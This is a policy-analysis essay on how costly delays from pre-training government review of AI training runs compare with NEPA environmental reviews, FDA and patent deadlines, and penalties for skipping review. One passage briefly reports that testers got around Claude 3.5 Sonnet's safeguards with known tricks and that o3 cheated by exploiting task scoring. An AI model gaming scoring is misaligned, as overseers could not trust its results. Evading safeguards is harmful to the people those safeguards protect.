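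Neither of the council's reports measures the time before the notice, so it is unknown whether agencies have moved more work into that period since 2023. If they have, part of any later fall in review times will occur only because the counting starts later.

An agency can also reset a deadline. The list of missed deadlines that the Council on Environmental Quality sent to Congress in 2025 includes an EA for a hydrogen plant in Louisiana. The Army Corps of Engineers began the EA in November 2023 and missed the one-year deadline. After the company resubmitted the project in April 2025, the Corps set a new deadline of 27 April 2026, nearly two and a half years after the EA began. In other cases the Corps extended a deadline weeks after it had passed.

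The official start date of a review would matter very little to an AI developer, because the developer's chips are idle from the day it is ready to train, whether or not an official has declared its application complete.

### Did 39 percent of reviews meet the new limit?

*Permitting Speeds Up, but 61% of Reviews Are Still Late*, from the conservative climate group C3, reports that 39 percent of the EISs completed since the Act met the two-year limit, up from 29 percent before. It credits the comparison to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. A July speech in the Congressional Record (2025) similarly claims that 61 percent of EISs "still take over 2 years".

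In the council's report, 39 percent is the share of EISs finished within two years, among all those completed from January 2021 to December 2024. The Council on Environmental Quality's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025), the accompanying press release, gives the same period. Agencies finished many of those EISs before the Act. The report doesn't give a figure of 29 percent for the earlier years. Its chart of review lengths shows that agencies finished 542 of all 1,903 EISs (28.5 percent) within two years, but the 1,903 include EISs completed after the Act.

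The think tank may have calculated its own figures from the council's spreadsheet. A share of 39 percent for June 2023 to December 2024 is plausible, since the yearly shares were 33 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. But the comparison would still be a poor test of the Act, because most of the EISs finished in those months had begun before it. Any EIS that began after 3 June 2023 and was in the council's data by the end of 2024 had taken less than 19 months, so it met the limit. Slower EISs that began at the same time were still unfinished.

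Many of the other 61 percent also should not be called late, because an EIS that began in 2019 had no statutory deadline for its first four years, and one that began later may have had a lawful extension.

The timing suggests that the Act has contributed little to the improvement so far. The share of EISs finished within two years rose from 24 percent in 2019 to 41 percent in 2022, the year before Congress passed the Act. It fell to 33 percent in 2023 and returned to 41 percent in 2024. In its press release, the council credits the Biden administration's changes, including $1 billion for staff and technology. Those changes may have helped, but an EIS finished in early 2021 after a typical 2.5 years had spent nearly all of that time under the first Trump administration.

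A fair test of the deadlines would measure the share of all EISs begun after the Act that were complete two years later, with unfinished ones included in the total. The Council on Environmental Quality proposed an analysis of this kind and said in January 2025 that it was too soon for data on the deadline's effect. By December 2026, two years had passed since the start of every EIS begun in the Act's first 18 months, so the test had become possible for that group. Zapatka and Landau plan to study the deadlines in later work. A bill passed by the U.S. House would require the council's annual reports through 2028 to separate data from before and after the Act.

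Compliance with the Act's page limits gives some indication of how agencies respond to it. An EA may have up to 75 pages and an EIS up to 150, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of an energy EIS fell from 260 pages to 212 after the Act, but 35 percent of the post-Act EISs still exceeded 300 pages and only 32 percent were within the normal limit of 150. Among EAs, which were mostly short already, 83 percent complied.

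### The deadlines agencies say they missed

The Act requires every lead agency to tell Congress each year which deadlines it missed and why. For its *2025 Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*, the Council on Environmental Quality asked 14 departments and 40 independent agencies about the period from 3 June 2023 to 3 June 2025. The council reported 153 late EAs and two late EISs in its letter to Congress of 17 June 2025. The Army Corps of Engineers had 85 of the late EAs and the Forest Service had 22.

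The list of only two late EISs does not show that agencies are meeting the two-year deadline, because no EIS that began under the Act could have missed it before 3 June 2025, the last day of the period. Both EISs on the list began earlier. One, on rules for sunscreen, started in 2021, and its deadline passed three weeks before the Act became law. The other concerns a power line near McClellanville, South Carolina. The Department of Agriculture began that review in 2005 and gave its deadline as January 2025.

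Historical shares suggest that agencies begin about 4,000 EAs a year. If so, about that many reached their one-year limit during the period, and the 153 reported as missing it are about 4 percent of them. The real share could be much higher, because agencies sent in their lists voluntarily and could avoid a missed deadline by extending it in time. The Department of the Interior, which manages a fifth of the country's land, did not report any. The list also has mistakes. For example, one review listed as "missed" was not due to begin until two weeks after the date of the letter.

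In August 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* still listed the 2025 report as the latest on missed deadlines. Individual agencies may have reported to Congress themselves, since the law requires them to.

### Is it the review that takes the time?

The agencies' explanations for their late EAs are some of the most detailed evidence on what slows a review. The health department's grant agency said all nine of its late EAs were delayed because grant recipients had not sent documents or had stopped replying. The housing department listed five apartment projects on which active review took no more than five to seven months, but the developers had spent another six to eight and a half months preparing their final applications. The Forest Service blamed a lack of staff for ten of its 22 late EAs.

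The Army Corps attributed delays to slow applicants, endangered species consultations, state water quality certifications and its own workload. On a highway project in South Carolina, it had to review more than 3,000 public comments. Government policy decisions also caused some delays. The Energy Department paused a gas export project in 2024 to study such exports in general, and President Trump's orders in January 2025 stopped two reviews of solar and wind projects.

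These explanations come from the agencies that were late, which have a reason to blame others, but outside studies also find causes beyond NEPA. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* summarizes a review of more than 40 documents for a group that favors strong regulation. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report in which factors outside the NEPA process caused the delay 68 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the agency, and a 2023 study of Forest Service projects in which EAs and EISs took up about a fifth of the total planned time. For wind and solar power, Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* concludes that other obstacles may matter more than environmental review.

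The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley makes the best case on the other side in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (2026). After collecting the available studies, he concluded that federal permitting substantially hinders infrastructure construction. Reviews are long and expensive, developers say that permitting affects whether they invest, and studies of state permitting laws have found heavy burdens. American construction costs also rose sharply at about the time the federal laws took effect. Bagley does not think anyone can reliably quantify the effect, because studies of real projects miss those that nobody proposed or that developers redesigned to avoid trouble, and because officials might do much of the same work even if Congress repealed the laws.

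These findings conflict less than they seem to. An endangered species consultation may delay an EIS, but a different law might have required that consultation anyway. Fear of a lawsuit, which Bagley thinks causes most of the cost, can lengthen a review without appearing on a list of reasons for the delay, because the agency responds by writing a longer document.

NEPA review times are a limited guide to delays in AI training, because many of the days in the council's figures would have passed even without a review, while a company looked for money or redesigned a road. A hold on a training run, by definition, begins when the developer is ready, so the review causes every day of it. A figure such as 2.4 years shows how long a federal process can stay open, but it probably overstates how long officials need to study a plan.

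### What has changed since 2025

Most of the rules that governed the reviews in the older data no longer apply. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its NEPA regulations, which had guided all agencies since 1978. An interim rule removing them took effect on 11 April 2025. The council published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January 2026, and it is identical to the interim rule, according to the National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026). Each agency now follows its own procedures within the limits of the statute.

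Several large agencies adopted shorter procedures in mid-2025. 100 Percent Fed Up's *President Trump's Permitting Overhaul Just Hit A Major New Milestone* (2026), an article on a pro-Trump website, repeats figures from a June 2026 White House release. According to the release, more than 60 agencies had changed or were changing their procedures, and they had adopted 195 categorical exclusions since Trump took office. The release also says that emergency procedures at the Department of the Interior can clear energy and mineral projects in under 28 days, but it gives no average for completed reviews.

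On 24 June 2026 the EPA proposed deadlines, page limits and more categorical exclusions for its own reviews. Guillén (2026), in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*, reports that the agency called the changes minor. The EPA's announcement contrasted an average of about four years for an environmental impact statement with a two-year deadline. Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, points out that comparing an average with a target does not show that reviews have become faster. As of 26 November, Johansson had found no evidence that the EPA had finalized the proposal.

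The *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, a website that tracks EISs, lists a July 2025 change to NEPA that lets a sponsor pay 125 percent of the cost of its review in exchange for a deadline of one year for an EIS or 180 days for an EA. If an EIS cost $2 million to prepare, the fee would be $2.5 million, which is less than half a day's rent on the idle reference cluster. Cutting a two-year review to one year would save $2.06 billion in rent. Whether agencies meet these deadlines will depend on whether they have enough staff.

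A recent Supreme Court ruling may affect review times more than any deadline. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an EIS for an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. Opponents argued that the EIS should also have covered the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Court ruled against them and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. Bagley argues that fear of lawsuits makes reviews long, and he expects time limits to achieve little unless the risk from the courts changes too. If he is right, agencies should now feel free to write shorter reviews. An EIS that began after the ruling could have run for at most 18 months by December 2026, so the ruling's effect on typical review times was not yet measurable.

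In October 2026 the legal scholar Dan Farber judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* (Farber 2026) that these changes together had "dramatically weakened" the law within three years. He found it remarkable that weakening it further was still a top priority for reformers. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had just introduced another permitting bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, which includes new provisions on timely reviews and a public tracker for permits.

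### Review lengths against the life of a chip

The table shows the cost of holding the reference cluster for each of these lengths, assuming the chips sit idle throughout and the rent stays at $2.35 per chip-hour.

| Length of hold | Counterpart under NEPA | Lost rent | Share of a three-year chip life | Share of a six-year chip life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Interior's emergency procedure (under 28 days) | $169 million | 3 percent | 1 percent |
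| One year | limit for an EA or a paid EIS | $2.06 billion | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Two years | limit for an EIS | $4.12 billion | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 2.4 years | median EIS, 2021–2024 | $4.94 billion | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| 4.5 years | mean EIS, 2010–2018 | $9.26 billion | 150 percent | 75 percent |

A two-year hold costs more than the chips' $4 billion purchase price because rent covers more than the chips. Switching the machines off for those two years would save about $147 million of electricity, reducing the loss to almost exactly $4 billion. If the review took as long as the average environmental impact statement in the 2010s, chips with a three-year life would be worn out or worthless 18 months before the decision.

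The assumption of constant rent becomes less realistic as the hold gets longer. If the rent fell by 30 percent each year as newer chips appeared, a two-year hold would cost $3.5 billion and a 4.5-year hold would cost $5.5 billion.

Even these lower figures assume that a developer leaves its chips idle throughout the review, which no sensible company would do. If a developer knew that approval took two years, it would apply first and order the chips to arrive shortly before the decision, and it would get newer chips as a result. A developer that already owned a cluster would use it for other work, or could sell it. If the other work earned 80 percent of the rent, two years of waiting would cost $823 million instead of $4.12 billion.

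So a long wait leaves few chips idle if everyone expects it, but the developer still gets its model years late, and its application becomes outdated in the meantime. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a plan that spent two years under review would describe a run needing nine times as much computing as the best methods would need by then.

Idle chips become a large cost again if the developer misjudges when the review will end, and NEPA's record suggests that the date would be hard to predict. Half of the EISs of 2010–2018 took between 2.2 and 6.0 years. If a developer relies on a two-year limit and has its chips delivered the day it expires, but the review takes 2.4 years, the cluster waits 146 days. That costs $823 million if the cluster is idle, or $165 million if other work brings in 80 percent of the rent. The developer could avoid this risk by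 ordering chips only after it has permission, but that would delay the training run until they arrive.

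## Do delay costs and deadlines make reviewers approve too readily?

Deadlines can push reviewers toward approval. The best evidence comes from the US patent office, where the same examiners' approval rates are up to 10 to 19 percentage points higher when they have about half as much time per application. Studies of drugs approved just before a deadline also suggest this effect, but researchers at the agency that approved them dispute the results. A longer pre-training review might still catch few extra dangers, because the reviewer has only a plan to examine and may finish checking it before the deadline.

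### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can wrongly approve a training run that goes on to do harm, or wrongly refuse or delay one that would have been safe. A longer review catches more dangerous runs, but it also holds up the harmless ones. One more day is worth its cost if

reduction in the chance of a wrongful approval × harm from a wrongful approval > cost of a day's delay

Suppose a wrongful approval would do $10 billion of harm and each day of delay costs $5.64 million, the rent on the reference cluster. An extra day of review is then worth its cost only if it reduces the chance of a wrongful approval by at least 0.056 percentage points, or about one in 1,800.

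The reviewer personally bears neither the loss from delay nor the harm from a bad approval, but hears far more about the delay. The developer can state its loss to the dollar and will repeat the figure to the agency, Congress and reporters. Harm from a bad approval may not appear until the reviewer has moved to another job. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) found that, among new drugs approved from 2001 through 2010, the first safety problem came to light a median of 4.2 years after approval. If the reviewer gives full weight to the delay but only a tenth to the harm, an extra day of review seems worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a wrongful approval by at least 0.56 percentage points, so the review ends sooner. In the extreme case, the reviewer rubber-stamps the application, approving it without examining it well enough to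 find a reason for refusal.

A deadline adds to the imbalance. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a missed deadline is obvious at once and may lead to the agency losing funding, while the damage a bad decision does to its reputation is uncertain and slow to appear.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) gives several reasons why hurried drug regulators lean toward approval rather than rejecting whatever they have no time to study. Agencies advertise how many drugs they have approved. Companies and sometimes patients protest as soon as an agency rejects a drug, but nobody sees the harm that the drug would have done.

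Officials can also be too cautious. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Reviewers get no such recognition for approving a good drug six months early, because the patients it saves never learn that they might have died waiting. According to Carpenter and colleagues, critics complained from the 1970s to the 1990s that the FDA took too long over the drugs it did approve.

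Reviewers tend to be cautious when a disaster would be sudden, public and easy to trace to one decision, and when the people who lose from delay are scattered. They tend to approve quickly if delay costs one well-organized company money every day and any harm would be slow or hard to trace. Pre-training reviewers could face pressure in both directions, because frontier developers are rich and well connected, but if an approved model caused a catastrophe, the public would want to know who had approved it. A reviewer might be lenient for years and then, after one serious accident, approve almost nothing.

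### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no effective deadline for reviewing new drugs. A 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for finishing nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, reduced to ten after 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

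Approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the new law, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth when the deadline moved to the tenth month.

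Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions, but it is harder to tell whether they made those decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first study of this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found later safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA said its records of approval times differed from those in the study. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

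Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports the new rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs approved near the deadline and 11 others, so four or five missing warnings could change the result considerably.

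The 2012 paper used 337 drugs and a longer follow-up. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience and the drug's priority. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Problem after approval | Near-deadline drugs relative to others | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
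| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for withdrawals is alarming but very imprecise, because withdrawals are rare. All 337 drugs in the study had won approval, so it cannot show that deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm came from rushing the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. Fewer drugs went before an advisory committee once the deadlines applied, and some FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels.

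In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected these results as well. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious omitted factors, and after correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and again found no link between the timing of the review and later safety problems. But only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 acquired a new boxed warning, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

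The study by Downing and colleagues is especially useful because the FDA's staff were defending the agency's record and Carpenter was defending an earlier paper. Downing's team followed 222 new drugs for a median of almost 12 years, and 71 had at least one safety problem. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many problems as others, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. However, drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer problems than the rest.

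Fast reviews therefore did no visible harm. The most likely explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases quickly, while hard cases are still open when the deadline arrives. If so, part of the extra risk among drugs approved near the deadline would come from the drugs themselves, not the deadline.

Cohen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators approve more drugs than usual in December, at the ends of months and before holidays. December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of those in their international sample, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

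Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. The European estimate is statistically significant, and the American one falls just short of significance after controlling for disease and year. Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried approval causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, though their calculation relies on often incomplete reports of suspected side effects. They could not measure how many patients the drugs helped, so they note that hasty approval could do good on balance if regulators are normally too strict.

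*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is compatible with a real deadline effect, because the law also brought money. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Extra staff may have made most reviews faster without making them worse, even if decisions in the last weeks before a deadline remained a problem.

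### Patent examiners with less time

Patents provide a cleaner test because the same examiner handles similar applications with more time and then with less. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied more than a million applications that the US patent office decided between 2002 and 2012. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allotted to an application by 10 to 15 percent. Examiners at the highest grade in the study get about half as much time as those at the lowest.

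Frakes and Wasserman followed individual patent examiners through their careers. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so newly promoted examiners don't receive better inventions. Some promotions raise pay without reducing review time, which helps to separate the effects of time and seniority. As their review time fell by half, examiners' grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience.

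The examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to write because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Both changes are what one would expect if time were the cause. The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Patent offices in Europe and Japan, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents on the same inventions.

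Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling the time patent examiners have for each application would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). That estimate assumes that even examiners who already have the most time would make good use of more.

This result is limited evidence about AI reviews, because the patent examiners were responding to their office's quotas and the comparison did not involve applicants' losses from delay. The findings are about having too little time, which is only one of the ways a costly hold might affect a reviewer.

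The law also presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who cannot set out a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, so a shortage of time leads to approvals. If a developer had to prove that its training run was safe, a reviewer short of time would have to refuse or keep the developer waiting. The Sanders-Casar bill would let a new department write the rules for its charters, so hurried officials might be too lenient or too strict, depending on whether the department had to justify a refusal or the developer had to prove safety.

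### Do quick environmental reviews attract lawsuits?

An agency can approve even a harmful project under NEPA, so refusal rates are a poor measure of review quality, and researchers look at lawsuits instead. In *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays*, a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, Rossetti (2021) found that agencies with short reviews are sued more often. The Forest Service was 1.4 times as likely to be sued as other agencies, while the Federal Highway Administration, whose reviews are slower, was 0.3 times as likely.

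Rossetti infers that careful documents are harder to challenge, and that forcing agencies to write faster could lead courts to send more of the work back. The government does lose more often in cases about the adequacy of an EIS than in cases about other NEPA questions.

But the type of project could explain the whole difference between the two agencies. The Forest Service approves logging, grazing and mining on public land. Environmental groups watch these projects closely, and public interest groups bring 59 percent of NEPA cases. Highway opponents also have less time to sue. A 2005 law gave them 180 days, while most other federal decisions could be challenged for six years.

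The comparison between agencies is consistent with the idea that haste makes reviews worse, but it is weak evidence. A fair test would compare quick and slow reviews of similar projects at a single agency, such as two timber sales in similar forests. Another would examine court outcomes after the median environmental impact statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, but the court data that Rossetti cites end in 2013.

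### How 90 days became 30

With AI, industry pressure affected the review rules before any reviewer could apply them. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that would have given the government up to 90 days to review the most powerful models before release, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, Lawfare reported. In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked for a 30-day review instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, BGR reported.

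Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the May draft and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called to warn that the order would slow innovation. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Sacks also worried that a voluntary review might later become mandatory.

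The industry was divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes the last-minute campaign against the order to Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, though Musk denied blocking it. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary system.

These reasons for postponing the order don't explain why the White House settled on 30 days. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, links the delay to concerns about American competitiveness and notes the shorter window in the final version. The cost of idle chips cannot have been the reason, since the review comes after training. A general fear of falling behind was enough to delay the order. If a mandatory review also left billions of dollars of chips idle, developers would have a much stronger case for shortening it.

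The same government could also be abruptly strict. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received the directive that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

### What testers can learn in a few weeks

Before the June order, some AI developers had agreed to let the government test their models. According to EY, the administration announced agreements on 5 May between several leading developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The most detailed public accounts of what short tests can cover predate these agreements.

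In the autumn of 2024, the center's predecessor and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They measured its skill at biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The American testers usually got around them with publicly known tricks. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In the spring of 2025, METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and found that the model sometimes cheated by exploiting how tasks were scored.

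A few weeks are therefore enough to find real problems in a finished model, but not necessarily all of them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, and that one of them said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Reviewers would have had time to find those in a 90-day review but not in a 30-day one. The newspaper also reported that by 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers only days.

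All of these tests require a model to exist. A pre-training reviewer cannot ask a plan to write a computer virus.

### When more time would help

A single drug application can run to 100,000 pages or more, including the results of trials in thousands of people. Even so, Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers probably could not have discovered most later safety problems from the data they had. Reviewers can spot missing security or poor testing in a developer's plan for a training run, but they can learn little from it about which abilities the finished model will have.

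A simple calculation shows how this affects the best length for a review. Suppose a planned run has a 10 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. Let s be the share of dangerous runs that a perfect examination of the application would reveal, and suppose reviewers find a tenth of whatever remains to be found each day. The expected harm they prevent on day n is

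$1 billion × s × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

If the plan could reveal 20 percent of dangerous runs, the first day of review prevents $20 million of expected harm. The thirteenth day prevents $5.65 million, almost exactly what it costs to keep the cluster idle for a day.

| Share of dangers the application could reveal | Daily cost of the hold | Last day worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $5.64 million (idle chips) | 13 |
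| 80 percent | $5.64 million (idle chips) | 26 |
| 20 percent | $1.13 million (other work earns 80 percent of the rent) | 28 |
| 80 percent | $1.13 million (other work earns 80 percent of the rent) | 41 |

In an example with invented numbers, extending the review of an uninformative plan from 13 days to 30 would cost $96 million in lost rent and prevent only $42 million of expected harm. Raising the possible harm tenfold, to $100 billion, would justify only three more weeks of review, or 34 days instead of 13, because reviewers soon learn most of what they can from the plan. Results from smaller models could be worth more than a later deadline.

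A longer review also does not guarantee more work on the application. A patent application can take several years to get a final decision, but the examiner spends an average of 19 hours on it. An AI agency with too few specialists could likewise take 90 days and spend most of them clearing a backlog. Hiring more specialists would cost less than waiting, because keeping the reference cluster idle for ten more days costs $56 million, enough to employ more than 200 specialists for a year at an assumed $250,000 each.

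More time and staff won't help if the reviewer has no power to act. If officials found a serious danger on the fifth day of a voluntary review, they could warn the developer, but the June order gives them no authority to stop the release.

For a reviewer who can refuse, the cost of the hold matters even if the deadline is generous. Suppose again that the reviewer gives the harm only a tenth of its proper weight. If the review plan could reveal 20 percent of dangerous runs, the reviewer values the first day of review at $2 million, less than the $5.64 million cost of leaving the cluster idle that day, and so approves at once. If running other work on the cluster reduced the cost to $1.13 million a day, the same reviewer would continue the review for six days.

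## Do delay costs lead developers to avoid review?

Costly delay gives developers a reason to avoid review. Large developers are more likely to change their plans, or to argue that the rule does not apply to them, than to train in secret. Leaving the reference cluster idle for 90 days costs about $508 million. If a developer had a 50% chance of being caught skipping review, the fine would have to exceed about $1.02 billion to deter it.

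### When avoidance pays

A developer that cares only about money will avoid review if

cost of the hold > chance of detection × penalty

At $5.64 million a day, a 90-day hold costs $508 million if the chips sit idle. The smallest fine that would deter a developer from skipping review is that cost divided by the chance of detection. If other work brings in 80 percent of the rent, the hold costs only $102 million, and the necessary fine also falls by 80 percent.

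| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the chips sit idle | Fine needed if other work earns 80 percent of the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $564 million | $113 million |
| 50 percent | $1.02 billion | $203 million |
| 10 percent | $5.08 billion | $1.02 billion |

Finding other work for the idle chips does as much to discourage developers from avoiding review as raising the chance of detection from 10 percent to 50 percent.

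Keeping the chips busy during a hold lowers the fine needed to deter a developer from skipping review by a smaller share if the developer is also losing customers. If all of Anthropic's recent growth depended on its next model, a 30-day delay would cost it at least $300 million in profit. Idle chips would add $169 million, for a total of at least $469 million. If Anthropic had an even chance of being caught skipping review, the fine would have to exceed $938 million to deter it, or $668 million if the chips were busy.

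The fines in current bills are small compared with the cost of holding compute idle. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on deployment sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. At that rate, even if detection were certain, a developer would have to be in violation for 508 days before the fines matched the cost of a 90-day idle hold.

Officials can also take back what a developer gained by avoiding review. If they catch the developer at the end of an unapproved 90-day run, delete the model and make it wait 90 days before starting again, the developer has saved no time and has wasted $508 million of computing. If it goes undetected, it saves $508 million. With a 50% chance of being caught, the expected gain from avoiding review is zero, even without a fine.

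Prison terms work differently from fines, which a company can budget for, because a manager has to serve the sentence personally. A manager who approves an illegal run receives only a small part of the $508 million and risks up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person acted at least recklessly, which is harder than showing that the run took place.

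Losing a licence could cost a developer more than any likely fine. If it would wipe out the entire value of a $1 trillion company, a one in 2,000 chance of detection would be enough to deter that company from avoiding review. A one-year ban that left the reference cluster idle would cost $2.06 billion, so it would deter avoidance if the chance of detection were above 25 percent.

These penalties deter only if developers believe the government will impose them. If officials have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation but courts impose the full penalty in only one case out of five, the overall chance of a violator facing the full penalty is 10 percent, and the penalty needed to deter violations rises to $5.08 billion. Fines are also limited by what a developer can pay. A start-up with a leased cluster and $200 million in the bank cannot pay $1 billion.

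### Lawful ways to avoid a hold

A developer may be able to avoid a hold legally by planning a smaller run, training in another country or starting before the rules apply. Concealment is illegal and means training without the required permission or giving officials false information. Penalties apply only to concealment, so raising them does not discourage developers from avoiding a hold legally.

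Planning a smaller run makes the most sense for developers just above the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would give up about 9 percent of its computing to stay below it. A developer that had planned to use the reference cluster for 90 days would give up about two-thirds, and might prefer to wait for review. Some legislators would count a smaller run as a success, since they chose the threshold in the belief that larger runs were more dangerous.

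Starting a run early to avoid review costs a developer less than holding chips idle. If better methods halve the computing needed every 240 days, a developer that begins a 90-day run 30 days earlier than planned needs about 9 percent more computing. That adds eight days and $46 million of chip time, compared with $508 million for a 90-day idle hold. The Sanders-Casar pause would start immediately, but developers would know about it while Congress debated the legislation. Legislators could reduce the rush to start early by applying the rules to runs already under way.

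Moving an existing cluster abroad is expensive. If the move took the chips out of use for six months, the lost rent would be $1.03 billion, twice the cost of the hold. The developer would also need a new building, which would cost about $2.1 billion at IREN's prices. Only a developer that expected many long holds would find the move worthwhile. Building the next cluster abroad would be much cheaper, so if a review did drive developers abroad, it would probably first affect where they planned new sites. Congress could limit this by applying the rule to American companies wherever they train, and export controls already restrict where the best chips can go.

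### French firms with 49 employees

Size thresholds in other laws show how companies respond in practice. In the period economists have studied, French companies that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and report their employment contracts to the government every month.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect using French tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the records showed more firms than expected at 49 employees and fewer just above that. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent stayed at that number for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

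Garicano and colleagues used the size of the pile-up, the gap above it and the smaller number of firms beyond the gap to estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. In their model, a firm gained from growing past 49 employees only if it could reach about 59. The duties cost a firm of that size about €14,000 a year, so a small cost was enough to influence firms near the threshold. They estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

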